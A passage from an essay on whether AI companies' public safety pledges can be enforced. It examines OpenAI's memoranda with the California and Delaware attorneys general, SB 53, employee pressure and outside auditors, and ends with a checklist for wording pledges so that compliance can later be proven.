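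The California memorandum addresses several problems that defeated earlier claimants. The signatories state that they have authority to bind their side, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorney general states that he is relying on what OpenAI told him, so OpenAI could hardly argue, as it did against Musk, that nobody had relied on its assurances. The written terms are complete, and no "other understandings, oral or otherwise" count. This clause protects both sides from later arguments about what somebody said in a meeting, but it also means any safety assurance OpenAI gave only in conversation has no force under the memorandum.

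Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there and can go to court for them. She identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries, the people its mission is supposed to protect, as "all of humanity".

The undertakings are weaker in other ways. The safety committee has the power to halt a release but no duty to do so in any specified case, so a court could not find a breach just because it approved a dangerous model. OpenAI's promise to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" sets no measurable standard. The nonprofit's control lasts only as long as it keeps a special class of shares, which its own board may give up. The attorney general and OpenAI can also end the memorandum by written agreement, so a future attorney general with different priorities could release the company from it.

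Campaigners disagree about the result. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the original plan, called the mission requirement critical and foundational. But in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Legal wording can't guarantee that the nonprofit will use its powers. However, the California memorandum requires annual public reports on progress toward the mission and regular meetings with the attorney general's office, so the state should have evidence if the nonprofit never uses them.

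### Would enforcement make companies promise less?

Companies have reason to promise less if courts can enforce what they say. A lawyer reviewing a safety framework under SB 53 will prefer "may consider" to "will". Voluntary commitments also let companies try measures before anyone knows which work. If companies were liable for every abandoned experiment, they would announce fewer of them, and outsiders would learn less about their plans.

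The counterargument is that an unenforceable pledge can be worse than none if people mistake it for protection. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. The researchers who joined Superalignment may have done so partly because of a number that OpenAI never defined. Governments can also be misled, or can use a pledge as a reason not to legislate. Basu reports that after the Accord, Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start".

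The evidence so far gives limited support to the worry that enforcement will make companies promise less. Companies were already writing vague frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic first softened its pause commitment when no statute could have penalized it for breaking the old one. Competition seems to explain those changes better than fear of lawsuits. The fines are also tiny, since $1 million is less than a millionth of the roughly $1.4 trillion valuation at which Basu reports OpenAI was seeking new funding. But the fines are new, and nobody can observe the promises that companies decided not to make. Anthropic also uses one document for the statute and another for its voluntary aims, as one would expect if enforceability did affect what companies were willing to put in binding form.

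The two concerns conflict less if the law treats plans and facts differently. A statute can set minimum promises that every large developer must make. Above that minimum, a company could set ambitious goals and change them, as long as it gave notice and reasons. But it would be liable for falsely claiming to have done something. A court would also find it easier to judge whether a test took place than what a chief executive privately intended. SB 53 is close to this arrangement, although its fines for violating a framework still give companies a reason to make the framework vague.

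### Pressure without a court

Staff are often the first to know that a company has broken a pledge, and they were the source of the reports about computing power. Leike wrote publicly after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. But Kahn reports that OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements under which it could take back their vested shares if they criticized it. Altman said that the company had never enforced the clause and was changing it. SB 53 now protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, though reporting a broken promise about a research budget might not qualify.

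Staff do not always push toward safety. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, saying it had lost confidence in his candor. Pressure from employees and Microsoft brought him back within five days, as Murray and Andhov recount.

Reputation depends on someone keeping a record of what companies say and do. Fortune (2025) describes *The OpenAI Files*, in which two nonprofit watchdogs collected legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts of OpenAI's conduct. *Silent Revision* similarly documented policies by comparing old and new versions. Lawsuits can add to this record even when the claimant loses, since few outsiders would have read Brockman's notes if Musk had not sued. The record can affect whether researchers accept a company's job offers and whether legislators believe its next pledge, though it doesn't force the company to do anything.

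Outside evaluators can check what the public cannot see, such as whether a test took place or how much computing power a team received. Their value depends on access to the records and freedom to publish. Under the Accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the four layers that Mascellino describes do not require the findings to be published. Such an auditor may get a problem fixed, but outsiders will not learn whether the company kept its commitment.

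### Recording a pledge so that someone can prove it later

OpenAI could have written its computing pledge like this: "From October 1, 2023 to June 30, 2027, the Superalignment team will receive at least 5 percent of the chip-hours available to OpenAI in each quarter. An outside auditor will publish the figure within 30 days of the quarter's end." The 5 percent is only an example, and it might have been less impressive than 20 percent when announced. But everyone would have known by the end of January 2024 whether OpenAI was keeping its word, without having to ask what anyone had privately meant.

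The checklist applies to a founder's assurance as well as to a company's policy.

| Item | What to write down | The failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | The full wording, in one dated document that both sides or the public can keep | Hanna needs the word "always", and none of her three emails contains it |
| Measurable trigger | A number, what it is a share of, when it applies and who measures it | OpenAI did not say how to count its 20 percent, and Blue's deal had no agreed deadline |
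| Named beneficiary | The people the pledge is for, and who represents them | The computing pledge was for humanity's benefit, but nobody in particular could complain |
| Authority to bind | The signer's position, and any board approval the promise needs | Superscope's president agreed to Tenzer's fee, and then the board voted it down |
| Dated reasons | Why the speaker is making the pledge, and what would justify abandoning it | Brockman's private notes became the best evidence of his intentions in 2017 |
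| Notice of changes | The old and new wording side by side, with reasons, before the change takes effect | Anthropic's announcement did not mention that it had dropped the promise to delete weights |
| Right to sue | Who may go to court, which court, and what it can order | The 2023 White House commitments had no enforcement terms, and neither does the 2026 Accord |
| Time limits | When the time to sue starts, and a date each year for confirming compliance in writing | Musk received a term sheet in 2018 and sued in 2024 |

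The annual confirmation is the easiest of these options for a company that refuses to let anyone sue. Each confirmation is a new, dated statement of fact, so a regulator who discovers a lie in the fourth year does not have to prove what anyone intended in the first year.
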